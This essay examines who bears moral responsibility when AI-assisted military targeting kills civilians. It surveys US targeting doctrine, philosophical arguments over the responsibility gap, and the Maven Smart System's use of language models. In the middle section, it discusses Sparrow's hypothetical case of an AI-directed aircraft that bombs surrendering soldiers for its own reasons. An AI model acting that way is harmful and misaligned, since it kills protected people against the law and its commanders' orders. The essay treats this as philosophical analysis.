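# Foundation Models in Military Planning and Targeting, and Who Is Responsible for the Results

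## How strikes are planned and what makes someone responsible for them

Armed forces decide what to attack through a staff process called targeting. Since 2023, several have added general-purpose AI models to the software used in that process, and the software now proposes targets, ranks them and drafts plans for a commander to approve. If a strike planned this way wrongly kills people, someone ought to answer for it, but it is not obvious who. Philosophers have argued over a similar problem for two decades, mostly about autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Whether their conclusions also apply to software that prepares decisions for people to make depends on how armed forces plan strikes and what makes someone responsible for them.

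In an invented case, a headquarters wants to stop rocket fire on a port. Its software sorts through drone video, intercepted calls and old reports, and ranks sixty buildings by how likely they are to hold rockets. It then drafts three options for the top-ranked building: two guided bombs at night, one smaller bomb at dawn, or a strike on the access road. An analyst checks the evidence, a lawyer reads the summary, and the commander chooses the two bombs at night. The building does hold rockets, but two families are asleep on the ground floor, and eleven people die. Another day of watching would have revealed the families, but the software didn't list waiting as an option.

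The commander gave the order, but chose from a list of options that a machine had written. The analyst correctly confirmed that there were rockets. The lawyer judged the strike by the facts in the summary, and the engineers who built the software had never heard of the port.

### Who does what before a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for US operations that involve several services, divides targeting into six phases. The phases can overlap, and the results of each cycle inform the next. In the first phase, the commander states objectives, sets priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and decides what the force may do to a target and whether anyone else may approve one.

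Intelligence staff do much of the next step, target development. Analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, such as its air defences or its fuel supply, and look for the parts on which each system depends. They open an electronic folder for each candidate target and record what they know about it, what it does for the enemy, and the legal position. If a candidate carries a high risk of error, or may also have civilian uses, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that it does not spread the risk of the strike. The agencies clarify what is uncertain, and the commander keeps the authority. A board then validates the candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force). Candidates that pass go on a target list. Hospitals,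 schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list. Staff nominate targets from the target list, rank them, and draw a line where the available resources will probably run out.

Targeting officers, or "targeteers", work out which weapon would have the intended effect and how many would be needed. Certified staff estimate the harm the strike would do to civilians and their property. A low estimate is not enough on its own to approve a strike, and if the expected harm passes a set threshold, the Secretary of Defense or the President must decide. Each estimate applies only to a particular weapon and target under particular conditions, and the Joint Chiefs warn that fairly small changes may invalidate it.

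The commander then approves, changes or rejects the draft list. Units receive their orders and plan their missions in detail. Before they attack, they have to confirm that they have the right target and that hitting it still serves the plan. The cycle ends with a damage assessment, which may lead to another strike.

All this suits targets that staff know about in advance. When a target turns up during the current day's operations, the force uses a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards apply, but staff may know less about the target when they strike it.

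Besides the target lists, planners write courses of action, or options that specify which forces do what, where and when. US planning staff develop and compare these options, then recommend one to the commander. The Sri Lanka Navy teaches a similar sequence, in which the staff wargames each option to find its weaknesses and risks, then compares the remaining options with one another and against set criteria before the commander decides.

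A military lawyer, called the staff judge advocate in the U.S. military, reviews the choice of targets and advises the commander, who makes the decision. The review covers, among other things, distinction (attacks may be aimed at fighters and military objects, but never at civilians as such) and proportionality (an attack is forbidden if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* also treats targeting as a function of command that depends on strategists, operators, intelligence staff and lawyers, each of whom knows things the others do not. Other people therefore do a great deal of sorting before a commander chooses, as they did long before AI. In the port case, software did much of this sorting.

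### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and gives a human decision-maker insights, rankings or recommendations. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives a fuller definition for military systems that include AI, based on six functions. The software takes in data of every kind and keeps a store of knowledge up to date. It produces information fitted to each user's role, such as likely threats and the units best placed to engage them, and lets users build their own displays. It automates some of the steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending a correctly formatted order. It also shares the store of knowledge among users and connects directly to older systems so that nobody has to retype anything. The automation matters for responsibility because a system with all six functions both advises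 on decisions and helps carry them out. Speed is a large part of the appeal. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that planning the aircraft and crews for a day of US air operations requires 72 hours of lead time, which they think such software could greatly shorten.

The AI inside can be narrow or general. A narrow program might only spot vehicles in aerial photographs, and its makers can say what its job is. A foundation model is general. Its developers train it on very broad data, and people then use it for many tasks it wasn't specifically built to do. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that mainly reads and produces text. A language-model agent is an LLM that plans steps, calls other software and acts on the results with little human input between steps. In the port case, an LLM might have summarised the intercepted calls, while an agent might have gathered the evidence,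 run the weapon calculations and written all three options before anyone reviewed its work.

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (lethal autonomous weapons systems), Oimann (2023) finds that most definitions describe a weapon that, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Writers often classify weapons by the human's role. A person "in the loop" selects the target and controls the attack, as with a remotely piloted aircraft. A person "on the loop" can intervene while supervising a system that acts by itself. Oimann puts Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, in this group. When people are "off" or "out of" the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A UN panel reported that a Kargu-2 drone may have attacked retreating soldiers in Libya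 this way.

Under this scheme, the port strike has a human firmly in the loop. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows it to find possible targets, track them, rank them and bring them to an operator's attention, provided that a human keeps control over the decision to select which ones to engage. A human can therefore be "in the loop" regardless of how the options reached that person and which options were dropped beforehand. Some critics similarly argue that the "loop" should include design and deployment as well as the moment of attack.

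### Responsibility, blame and liability

When we call people responsible for something, we mean that they should be able to explain what they intended and believed, or that others may rightly resent, thank, censure or praise them for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) adopts this account from earlier philosophers, along with the idea that responsibility requires control "in a suitable sense", as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza put it. For Matthias, this means that the agent must know the particular facts surrounding the act and be able to choose freely from a suitable set of available alternatives.

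Philosophers usually separate these into a control condition and an epistemic condition, which concerns knowledge. The epistemic condition normally includes what a person *should* have known, since otherwise anyone could escape responsibility by not looking. Both conditions matter at the port. The commander did not know about the families, so it matters whether a reasonable officer would have asked. The commander did choose freely among three options, but those options may have been inadequate because waiting was not one of them.

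Someone can be responsible for a harm without being to blame for it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, illustrate this with an anti-malarial drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. The company that sells the drug is responsible for the hallucinations because it knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm. However, one patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug has failed to meet its required standard. That depends on how often they occur across everyone who takes it, and on what rate is acceptable given the protection the drug provides. For some harms, nobody is even responsible. If a soundly built bridge collapses in rain that engineers expect once in 300 years, Simpson and Müller consider the deaths tragic but no one's fault.

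Legal liability is exposure to a legal consequence, such as a prison sentence or an order to pay compensation, and the rules vary from country to country. A court may make a manufacturer pay without finding that anyone behaved badly, and a person may deserve blame for something no law forbids. Liability and moral blame overlap most in criminal law, which, as Oimann notes, generally deals with moral wrongs.

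Some cases involving machines are easy to judge by any of these measures. An engineer who programs a weapon to hunt civilians has used it as a tool for a crime, and so has an operator who sends one on an unlawful attack. Oimann describes the hard cases as those where a weapon causes harm though no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The port strike may or may not raise a similar difficulty. If the staff had good reason to look for families and did not, it is an ordinary case of negligence, even though software was involved.

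### Matthias's argument from learning machines

Matthias begins with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. By specifying what a machine will do in normal use, the maker hands control of it to the operator. A man who burns his house down with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that. In some accidents nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. One example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole while a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm with a twenty-minute radio delay.

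In another version of the example, the vehicle learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has covered, notes how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses this information to choose its own route. It again falls into a hole, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can answer that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias also gives examples on Earth, including a lift that adapts to traffic in a tower block and strands an executive on the 34th floor before an important meeting. These cases involve a responsibility gap, in which the harm looks like the kind someone should answer for, but nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible.

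Matthias's examples rest on the claim that programmers have less control over machines that learn than over ordinary code. A programmer can read ordinary code line by line and correct it, so its errors are the programmer's. A neural network, the kind of program on which today's language models run, stores what it has learned in numerical weights. Its makers cannot read this knowledge directly and have to infer it by testing. If the machine also keeps learning by trial and error while in use, errors are part of the method rather than a defect that a better engineer would have removed. Matthias does not think human supervision helps much either, because people use such machines precisely where no expert is available, or where the machine works faster or has more information than its supervisor. He argues that society can either give up the machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the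 responsibility gap.

The argument's point about unreadable weights applies fully to LLMs. Its point about learning in use applies less well, because many deployed models keep the same weights between updates, though their output still varies greatly with the text and data users enter.

### Sparrow's bombed column

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew the stronger conclusion that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rules of war also depend on responsibility, since an order to spare civilians means little if no one answers for breaking it. Sparrow accepts that war will always produce some accidents without a culprit, but he objects to a weapon that by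 its nature typically leaves nobody responsible.

In Sparrow's test case, an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the attack would frighten others who were watching. There is no targeting error or confusion in its orders. A human who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow considers who might face one in this case.

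The designers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More fundamentally, a system that learns and makes its own choices will make some that its designers could not predict or control. Blaming the designers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

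Holding the commanding officer responsible seems more plausible. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that miss their target, and Sparrow allows that the comparison may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets. Orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choices.

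The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding it responsible makes sense only if punishing it does, and punishment has to make the guilty party suffer in a way that others can take seriously. Docking a robot's wages or cutting its power would not do that. A machine that could truly suffer would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of soldiers would have no moral advantage.

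Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to answer for what they do. Matthias's concern is that nobody can predict or control what a learning machine will do, but Sparrow thinks the commander is not responsible because someone or something else made the choice. He observes that a child assassin might be a more reliable way of killing a particular person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He does not claim to know when a machine's choices become its own in this sense, and his argument applies only if some machines reach that point. He also exempts the weapons of his own day. He thinks a fire-and-forget missile, which pursues a set kind of target after launch, raises no ethical question that other long-range weapons do not. Simpson and Müller, among others, deny that even the advanced machines would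 create the responsibility gap he describes.

Sparrow agrees that having a human approve every attack avoids the dilemma for a while, though he expects the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links to push people out of the decision eventually. But he also describes a case where human approval may not settle who is responsible. A fighter pilot's computer interprets radar and other sensor data and displays each object as an icon, marked as friend or foe, with its threat level and likely path. The pilot makes the final decision and fires. Sparrow asks whether it is still right to hold the pilot responsible if the icon was wrong, and who is responsible for the judgements the pilot relied on. He leaves both questions open. The commander at the port is in much the same position, but has more time, a staff to consult, and a list of things to do that the software also wrote.

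## Why narrow autonomous weapons are said to leave no responsibility gap

Sparrow's argument applies only to weapons whose actions neither the makers nor the commander can fairly be held responsible for. Several philosophers deny that armed forces have such weapons or will soon get them. They argue that some person or body is always responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. The examples in these no-gap arguments usually involve a weapon with one kind of job, such as patrolling an area for enemy vehicles or lying in wait for submarines. The philosophers disagree about why someone is responsible for the weapon's mistakes, and about how much responsibility there is when everyone involved was careful.

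### Giving a weapon to a child

Simpson and Müller accept much of Sparrow's account. They agree that children can be in the in-between state he describes, citing the murder of James Bulger, a British toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed in 1993. Simpson and Müller hold that if the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully morally responsible for it.

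Simpson and Müller think child soldiers are a different matter, although Sparrow used them as his comparison. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group active in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children, armed them and led them out to kill. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adult lieutenants who took part are clearly responsible for those killings. The case is easy because Kony wanted the killings, but they expect the same result where the task is legitimate. An adult who gives a learner the keys to a car and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner can nearly drive. Likewise, a robot being nearly autonomous does not excuse the people who send it to fight, who will usually include senior officers and politicians.

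In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman makes a similar point with a real soldier. Steven Green, an American private in Iraq, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Before the murders, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his unit kept him on duty. Schieman blames Green without reservation and also blames the officers who left him armed. The doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, covers what commanders should have known as well as what they knew. Schieman thinks commanders have the same duty towards autonomous weapons, and must judge what a weapon is fit to do and use it only for that. The argument is stronger morally than legally, because the treaty rule Schieman quotes concerns breaches by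 a subordinate, and Schieman regards the weapon as a tool.

Kony and the officers who commanded Green all had good reason to expect wrongful killings. A commander has no such reason when a weapon has passed its tests and makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Deploying it doesn't seem negligent, but it will still occasionally kill the wrong people. Simpson and Müller need a different argument for those deaths, and they take it from engineering.

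### How reliable a weapon has to be

The term "tolerance level" refers here to the degree of reliability a system has to meet. Whoever sets it must weigh the cost of making the system more reliable against the system's value, the harm a failure would do, and who would suffer that harm. Engineers usually receive the result as a specification. For example, a bridge might have to stand for a hundred years, in temperatures from −20 to +50°C, through earthquakes of up to 5.0 on the Richter scale, under vehicles of no more than five tons.

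Once a bridge has a specification, responsibility for most collapses is easy to assign. A driver who takes a seven-ton truck across, over the weight limit, is responsible if the bridge collapses. So is an engineer who put too much sand in the concrete, and probably the inspector who passed the work. If the engineer met a legal standard that was laxer than morality requires, and could not have been expected to realise this, the public is responsible. Nobody is responsible only when the cause is something like the once-in-300-years rain, which the bridge was not required to withstand.

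For the anti-malarial drug mefloquine, the tolerance level is a rate, such as hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. The company remains responsible for every case and may owe compensation. But if the drug is worth having and as reliable as required, the company has done nothing blameworthy. Simpson and Müller's reason is that you cannot blame people for not doing what they were not required to do.

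Simpson and Müller then treat a weapon in the same way. Public authorities decide how reliably it must attack only combatants, engineers build it to that level, and commanders use it only within the stated limits. Anyone who fails to do their part is to blame for the deaths that result. Some deaths may still occur even if everyone does their part. Simpson and Müller imagine an approved weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and they say no one would be to blame for the attack on the non-combatant. This is the blameworthiness gap, where people are responsible for a system but nobody deserves blame for the harm it did. They describe the victim's right to life as "infringed", meaning that the attackers had sufficient justification for overriding it, rather than "violated", which would mean that they did not.

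The two comparisons differ on who is responsible. The drug company is responsible even for the hallucinations it isn't to blame for, but nobody is responsible for what happens to the bridge in the flood. A weapon that goes wrong at a known, accepted rate is like the drug, while one that goes wrong in freak conditions nobody was required to plan for is like the bridge. Simpson and Müller grant that engineered systems can leave a responsibility gap in the second case. They claim only, against Sparrow, that a robot's near-autonomy does not create a gap.

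A more serious objection is that civilians on the other side bear the risk without having agreed to it, while the army that sends robots has taken its own soldiers out of danger. Simpson and Müller illustrate the objection with *The Wind in the Willows*: if only Toads own cars, and Rats, Moles and Badgers always walk, then someone is to blame every time a car hits a pedestrian. On this view, the tolerance level would have to allow no failures at all.

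They reply that the civilians are already in a war. If a civilian's risk of unjust death is lower when the attacking force includes robots than when it is entirely human, the civilians gain too, much as villagers gain from a dam that might burst but stops more floods than it causes. The soldiers gain more, but it would be odd to keep everyone in greater danger for the sake of equality. On their view, a force that includes robots must therefore put civilians at less risk of unjust death than an entirely human force would, and that risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

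This seems right, but it makes the permission depend on a comparison that someone must be able to make. Simpson and Müller call it a deep and difficult question whether r₂ will be higher or lower. They are most confident about air-to-air combat, the sea floor and space, where there are few civilians, and about targets with distinctive heat and shape, such as armoured vehicles. They also concede that the weapons might make governments too willing to go to war. Each operation could then be safer for civilians while more civilians die overall. They treat this as a separate objection that their argument doesn't settle.

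### Control over a risk

None of this explains how a commander can satisfy the control condition when the weapon picks the targets. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich tried to explain this in 2019, starting from a fairly demanding definition of control. Under this definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the commander gave it, and in none of them if the commander withheld it.

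An order to bomb a particular compound at a set time passes this test if the weapon is reliable. An order to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets fails it, because on a similar day the weapon might have bombed a different target or none. Himmelreich accepts that the commander therefore does not control whether the weapon bombs this particular target. But the commander does control a broader outcome, which is that the weapon flies and either bombs something or doesn't. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome.

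Three claims conflict: the commander does not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. Some philosophers reject the first claim by using a weaker definition of control. Others reject the second, for instance because they think luck can affect what we are responsible for. Himmelreich rejects the third and holds that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for having taken the risk.

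Himmelreich offers a case to answer the objection that this may be an evasion. A killer has two captives and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer didn't control which captive died, but nobody would excuse the killer for that reason. A critic can answer that the killer meant harm and the commander did not, so Himmelreich adds a second case. The head of a mountain rescue service orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger both die. Even if the order was correct, the person who gave it still has to explain it and perhaps apologise to the families. Himmelreich calls this being answerable. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on the evidence available and whether the decision was reckless or negligent.

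The difficulty with the broader outcome is that "it bombs something or it doesn't" describes every flight the weapon could make, so controlling that outcome is the same as controlling the launch. Himmelreich could agree and say that the launch was the gamble. But gambles differ, and how much a commander has to answer for surely depends on what the commander knew about the odds. On this epistemic condition, Himmelreich argues briefly that any commander can foresee mistakes, because no soldier or weapon tells legitimate from illegitimate targets perfectly, and that armed forces test new weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. The first point is true of every soldier and weapon, so it gives a commander no guidance. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second point, which applies only to weapons that someone can test in the relevant way.

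Himmelreich also limits the claim to commanders who really could have avoided the risk by choosing not to deploy the weapon. Himmelreich leaves open how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took.

### Agents, tools and accidents

Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks the gap results from a confusion about what the machine is. If it is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it can respond to moral reasons and bear responsibility. It may also have rights, so reprogramming it or making it fight for us could be a serious wrong. If it isn't an agent, responsibility falls on the people in the causal chain, according to what they knew or should have known and whether they could have done otherwise. If none of them could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure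 in war. Robillard favours the view that such weapons are not agents and that their software is a set of human decision procedures in coded form.

The weak point of this argument is its "either/or", because Sparrow's argument is about machines in between, and Simpson and Müller accept that the boys who killed James Bulger were in between too. Robillard does allow for degrees, and thinks a machine would carry responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. But if a machine carried a third of the responsibility and could not suffer or explain itself, nobody could be held to account for that third, which is very close to what Sparrow feared. Schieman has a better answer for doubtful cases, based on how the law treats teenagers. When people are unsure of someone's judgement, they grant limited permissions and keep the dangerous decisions for themselves. Commanders can do the same with machines,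 and they are responsible if they grant too much.

Calling the remaining harms accidents can also look like relabelling, since Matthias's point was that learning machines will produce harms that nobody could foresee. Robillard can reply that people can foresee a pattern even when they cannot foresee each instance. After a type of weapon has hit several buses, hitting another is ordinary negligence rather than an accident, whatever went on inside the machine. This reply works only if the weapon's failures repeat often enough for someone to notice.

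A reader who commented on Robillard's post raised a more practical worry. So many people train, program, approve and launch such a weapon that each person's connection to a death is very weak, and a court or an inquiry may never work out who owes what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter that also denies the gap, separates this problem from the one Matthias described. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, nearly 200 people died because of open doors, an unstable ship, a crewman asleep and a design without warning lights. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was deciding how responsible each of them was. This distinction answers the philosophical question but is less help to the victims' relatives, who may wait just as long to learn who was responsible, whichever problem causes the delay.

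### The decision to deploy

Wood (2024) thinks participants in the debate have lost sight of how armed forces work. In a reply to Isaac Taylor's work on collective responsibility and AI, Wood argues that in almost all cases one or more people are plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. The general point is hard to dispute, because a person has to decide to deploy the weapon.

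*The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes the same argument directly against Sparrow, claiming that the control condition holds because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon. Stated this simply, the argument proves too much, because being able to prevent something by never starting is a very weak kind of control. Someone also chose to switch on Matthias's learning vehicle on Mars, and that choice gave nobody control over where it drove.

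The decisions a commander can make before deploying a weapon strengthen the argument. The US Navy's Captor, a mine that entered service in the late 1970s, lay under water until it detected a submarine and then released a torpedo. The Navy said the mine could distinguish the sound of a Russian attack submarine from other traffic. Schieman assumes that it sometimes got this wrong, as every such system does, and holds the Navy responsible for choosing when, where and how to lay the mines so that mistakes were unlikely to kill civilians. Wood (2026) likewise counts limits set before release as a form of control, reasoning that a weapon acting within them extends its user's will. Wood assumes throughout that states act in good faith and try to obey the law.

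The decision also has to be the commander's own. *Meaningful human command* (2023) holds that commanders who lack autonomy when they deploy a weapon cannot bear moral or legal responsibility for what they do. Commanders can take advice and still be autonomous, as long as the advice doesn't override their reasoning. This condition is usually easy to meet with a mine or a missile, because the weapon plays no part in persuading anyone to use it.

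### One radar signature, one box, thirty minutes

A commander can settle much in advance, as in this invented example. An enemy air-defence radar switches on for a few minutes at a time and then moves. The commander has a small flying munition that detects that radar model's signature, its pattern of frequencies and pulses. The munition will search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for thirty minutes, and nobody can recall it after launch. If it detects the signature, it dives on the source. Otherwise, it flies to an empty field and destroys itself.

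The commander doesn't know where the munition will strike, or whether it will, but it can go wrong in few ways. It can miss, dive on the wrong transmitter, or dive on the right one while civilians are nearby. The seeker locked on in ten of 500 trials against civilian radars, or 2 per cent. A survey of the box finds two civilian radars, one at a harbour and one at a weather station. If the enemy radar stays silent, and the two chances are independent, the probability of a dive on one of the civilian radars is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 per cent. Because ten errors in 500 trials is a small sample, the true probability might be anywhere from about 2 to 7 per cent. The commander can know both the estimate and this range.

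The commander can also halve the risk by moving the edge of the box inland to leave out the harbour. The thirty-minute limit matters because the survey goes out of date as people and vehicles move. The seeker has no information about bystanders, so staff have to estimate the danger to them separately, from the size of the warhead and what is near the places where the radar could set up. If there is a school in the box, the commander can launch at night.

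*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives a similar account of the law on such weapons. Missiles that home in on radar signals and anti-tank weapons that recognise armoured vehicles will sometimes hit civilian objects that match their target profile, such as heavy construction vehicles. If the weapon is reliable, these errors are fairly predictable. They do not make the weapon itself unlawful, but they may make a particular use of it unlawful, depending on which civilians are likely to be there, what other weapons are available and how important the target is. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided.

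Suppose the munition hits the weather station and kills two technicians. The commander did not choose the station as a target, but accepted a known risk of hitting it and has to answer for that, as Himmelreich argues. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on how important the radar was, and on whether a smaller box or another weapon would have served. If the manufacturer had falsified the trials, the manufacturer would be to blame instead. If the commander had used the munition over a crowded shipping lane, where nobody had tested it, the commander would have exceeded its approved limits. If everyone did their job and the 4 per cent chance came up, the deaths fall into Simpson and Müller's blameworthiness gap. Sparrow would not object, since he exempts fire-and-forget weapons from his argument.

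### The bounded-envelope premise

The verdicts are easy to reach in this example because the munition's task is fixed before launch, its output is of one known kind (a dive on a transmitter), testers have measured its error rate in conditions like those of its use, and a person who knows all this decides to release it. Engineers use the term "operating envelope" for the tasks and conditions for which a system has been specified, tested and approved. The no-gap arguments largely rely on what can be called the bounded-envelope premise, the assumption that a system's tasks and conditions of use are limited and known before anyone uses it.

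The arguments do not all rely equally on this premise. The tolerance level depends on it completely, because a system can only be judged reliable enough for a particular task under particular conditions. Without the premise, Himmelreich's definition of control would still hold, but the commander would not know the odds. Robillard needs it to tell negligence from accident, since what people should have foreseen depends on what testing could have shown them. Wood's point that someone decided to deploy the system holds for any system, but without the premise that decision might be poorly informed.

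Unlike the other arguments, the comparison with child soldiers doesn't depend on a known error rate. Arming a ten-year-old is clearly wrong without one, and a commander who sends out a weapon whose limits nobody has established may be negligent for that reason. So if the error rate of some system, such as a general-purpose language model, is unknown, it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible. The people who chose to use the system could no longer argue that the risk was known and acceptable, and would have to justify using it at all.

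Even for a radar seeker, the premise is less secure than it looks from the arithmetic, because the enemy can change the conditions. A crew that learns how the munition works can put a cheap transmitter with the right signature on the roof of an apartment block. The seeker would then work perfectly and kill the residents, and the 2 per cent from the trials would not apply. Simpson and Müller expect opponents to learn quickly which camouflage and tactics work, and to use human shields, but they do not think this defeats their case. The best reply on their behalf is that a commander who hears of one such decoy has to expect more, and can stop using the munition, confine it to open country or have it tested again. Testers have only one signature and one kind of attack to examine, so they can find out fairly quickly whether the old figures still hold.

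## What language models do in choosing and preparing targets

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-enabled targeting and command software, takes in data from well over a hundred sources, whereas the radar-seeking munition has one sensor and looks for one thing. Maven helps with most of the steps between spotting a vehicle and checking whether a strike destroyed it. Language models do only part of this work. The system ran without them for years, so a report that "AI" picked targets in Iran could refer to several quite different programs.

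### The parts that came first

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir then became the main industry partner, and it is the lead software contractor for the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, began trying the platform in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the first test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the corps had made the software central to its targeting.

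The system combines drone and satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly units on a single map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. The map replaces a collection of separate terminals, some of which gave analysts their information as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Combining the sources doesn't verify them, so the intelligence staff who maintain each one still have to. If they leave a record uncorrected for years, it can appear beside live video, and preliminary findings on the strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, point to an outdated record.

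Computer-vision models then search the images. When a model detects an object it has learned to recognise, it draws a yellow box around it and attaches a label, which an analyst confirms or corrects. Developers often train or tune these models for particular tasks, so users can notice when one gets worse. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers who saw an algorithm's performance drop as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. The models only locate and label objects, so if one marks a lorry outside a warehouse, staff still have to establish what the lorry carries and who else uses the building.

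If an analyst thinks the object may be a lawful target, the software routes a request through the chain of command to the people who can approve or reject it. To pair the target with a weapon, another program ranks aircraft or launchers using the target's position and the location, capabilities and limits of friendly forces. An operator compares the options by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, and can order the strike from the same screen. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian, adds that the software also factors in weapon stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets. A program can calculate a ranking like this from numbers, without a language model. After the strike, users watch the same feeds to assess the damage and record their assessments in the system.

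AI tools in Maven also perform or help with tasks such as estimating civilian harm and modelling courses of action, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The degree of automation varies by task, and RUSI considers it unclear how closely people oversaw these tools in Iran.

### What the language model adds

Palantir connects language models to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP. In November 2024 it announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring Anthropic's Claude models to classified networks through AIP. Claude then supplied Maven's language functions until the Pentagon replaced it in 2026.

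With an LLM in the system, a user can type a question in ordinary English instead of searching the map and databases by hand. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes three tools. Maven Threads analyses documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and software. Maven Logic lets people build new LLM functions without writing code, so staff can presumably use the model for tasks Palantir didn't plan for. Another feature in the same system, unrelated to choosing targets, uses an LLM to search the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with which ally.

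Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), described two uses closer to targeting in an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson. LLMs can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time.

In the port case, suppose a vision model had marked 4,000 vehicles over three weeks. An analyst asks which buildings covered lorries had visited at night more than twice, and receives six addresses with a paragraph on each. The vision model found the lorries, a database stored the times and places, and the language model turned the question into a search and the results into prose. The analyst is the first person who can check the answer, and this is harder than checking a yellow box. The analyst can check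 a box by looking at the picture inside it, but checking the words "no sign of residents" requires going back through the records, which is the work the analyst was using the model to avoid.

Palantir's public demonstrations show AI recommending actions as well as answering questions. In one from 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action, and uses the same window to move parts of the plan forward. CSIS notes that this scenario illustrated planned features. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an AIP agent receives detections from drone sensors and recommends what to do next.

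The best first-hand description of what the Pentagon had in early 2026 comes from Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she compares Claude's role to that of a chatbot rather than a free-roaming agent. She says it sat on top of existing software, was available only in certain places, and had no connection to weapons. Maven as a whole can transmit a strike order, but by Kahn's account Claude could not issue one.

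### What the speed figures measure

Nearly every account of Maven repeats the claim that 20 people can now do the work of 2,000, which comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this result to 2022, and Probasco's team did its interviews between June 2023 and February 2024. Claude had not been added to Maven by either date, so the reduction in staff came from older software, which gave the cell direct access to satellite data, marked images automatically and passed requests along digitally.

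Scarlet Dragon exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. They are good evidence that a small team can process targets quickly, but weaker evidence about mistakes like the one in the port case, because nobody lives in the practice targets. Army leaders also hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

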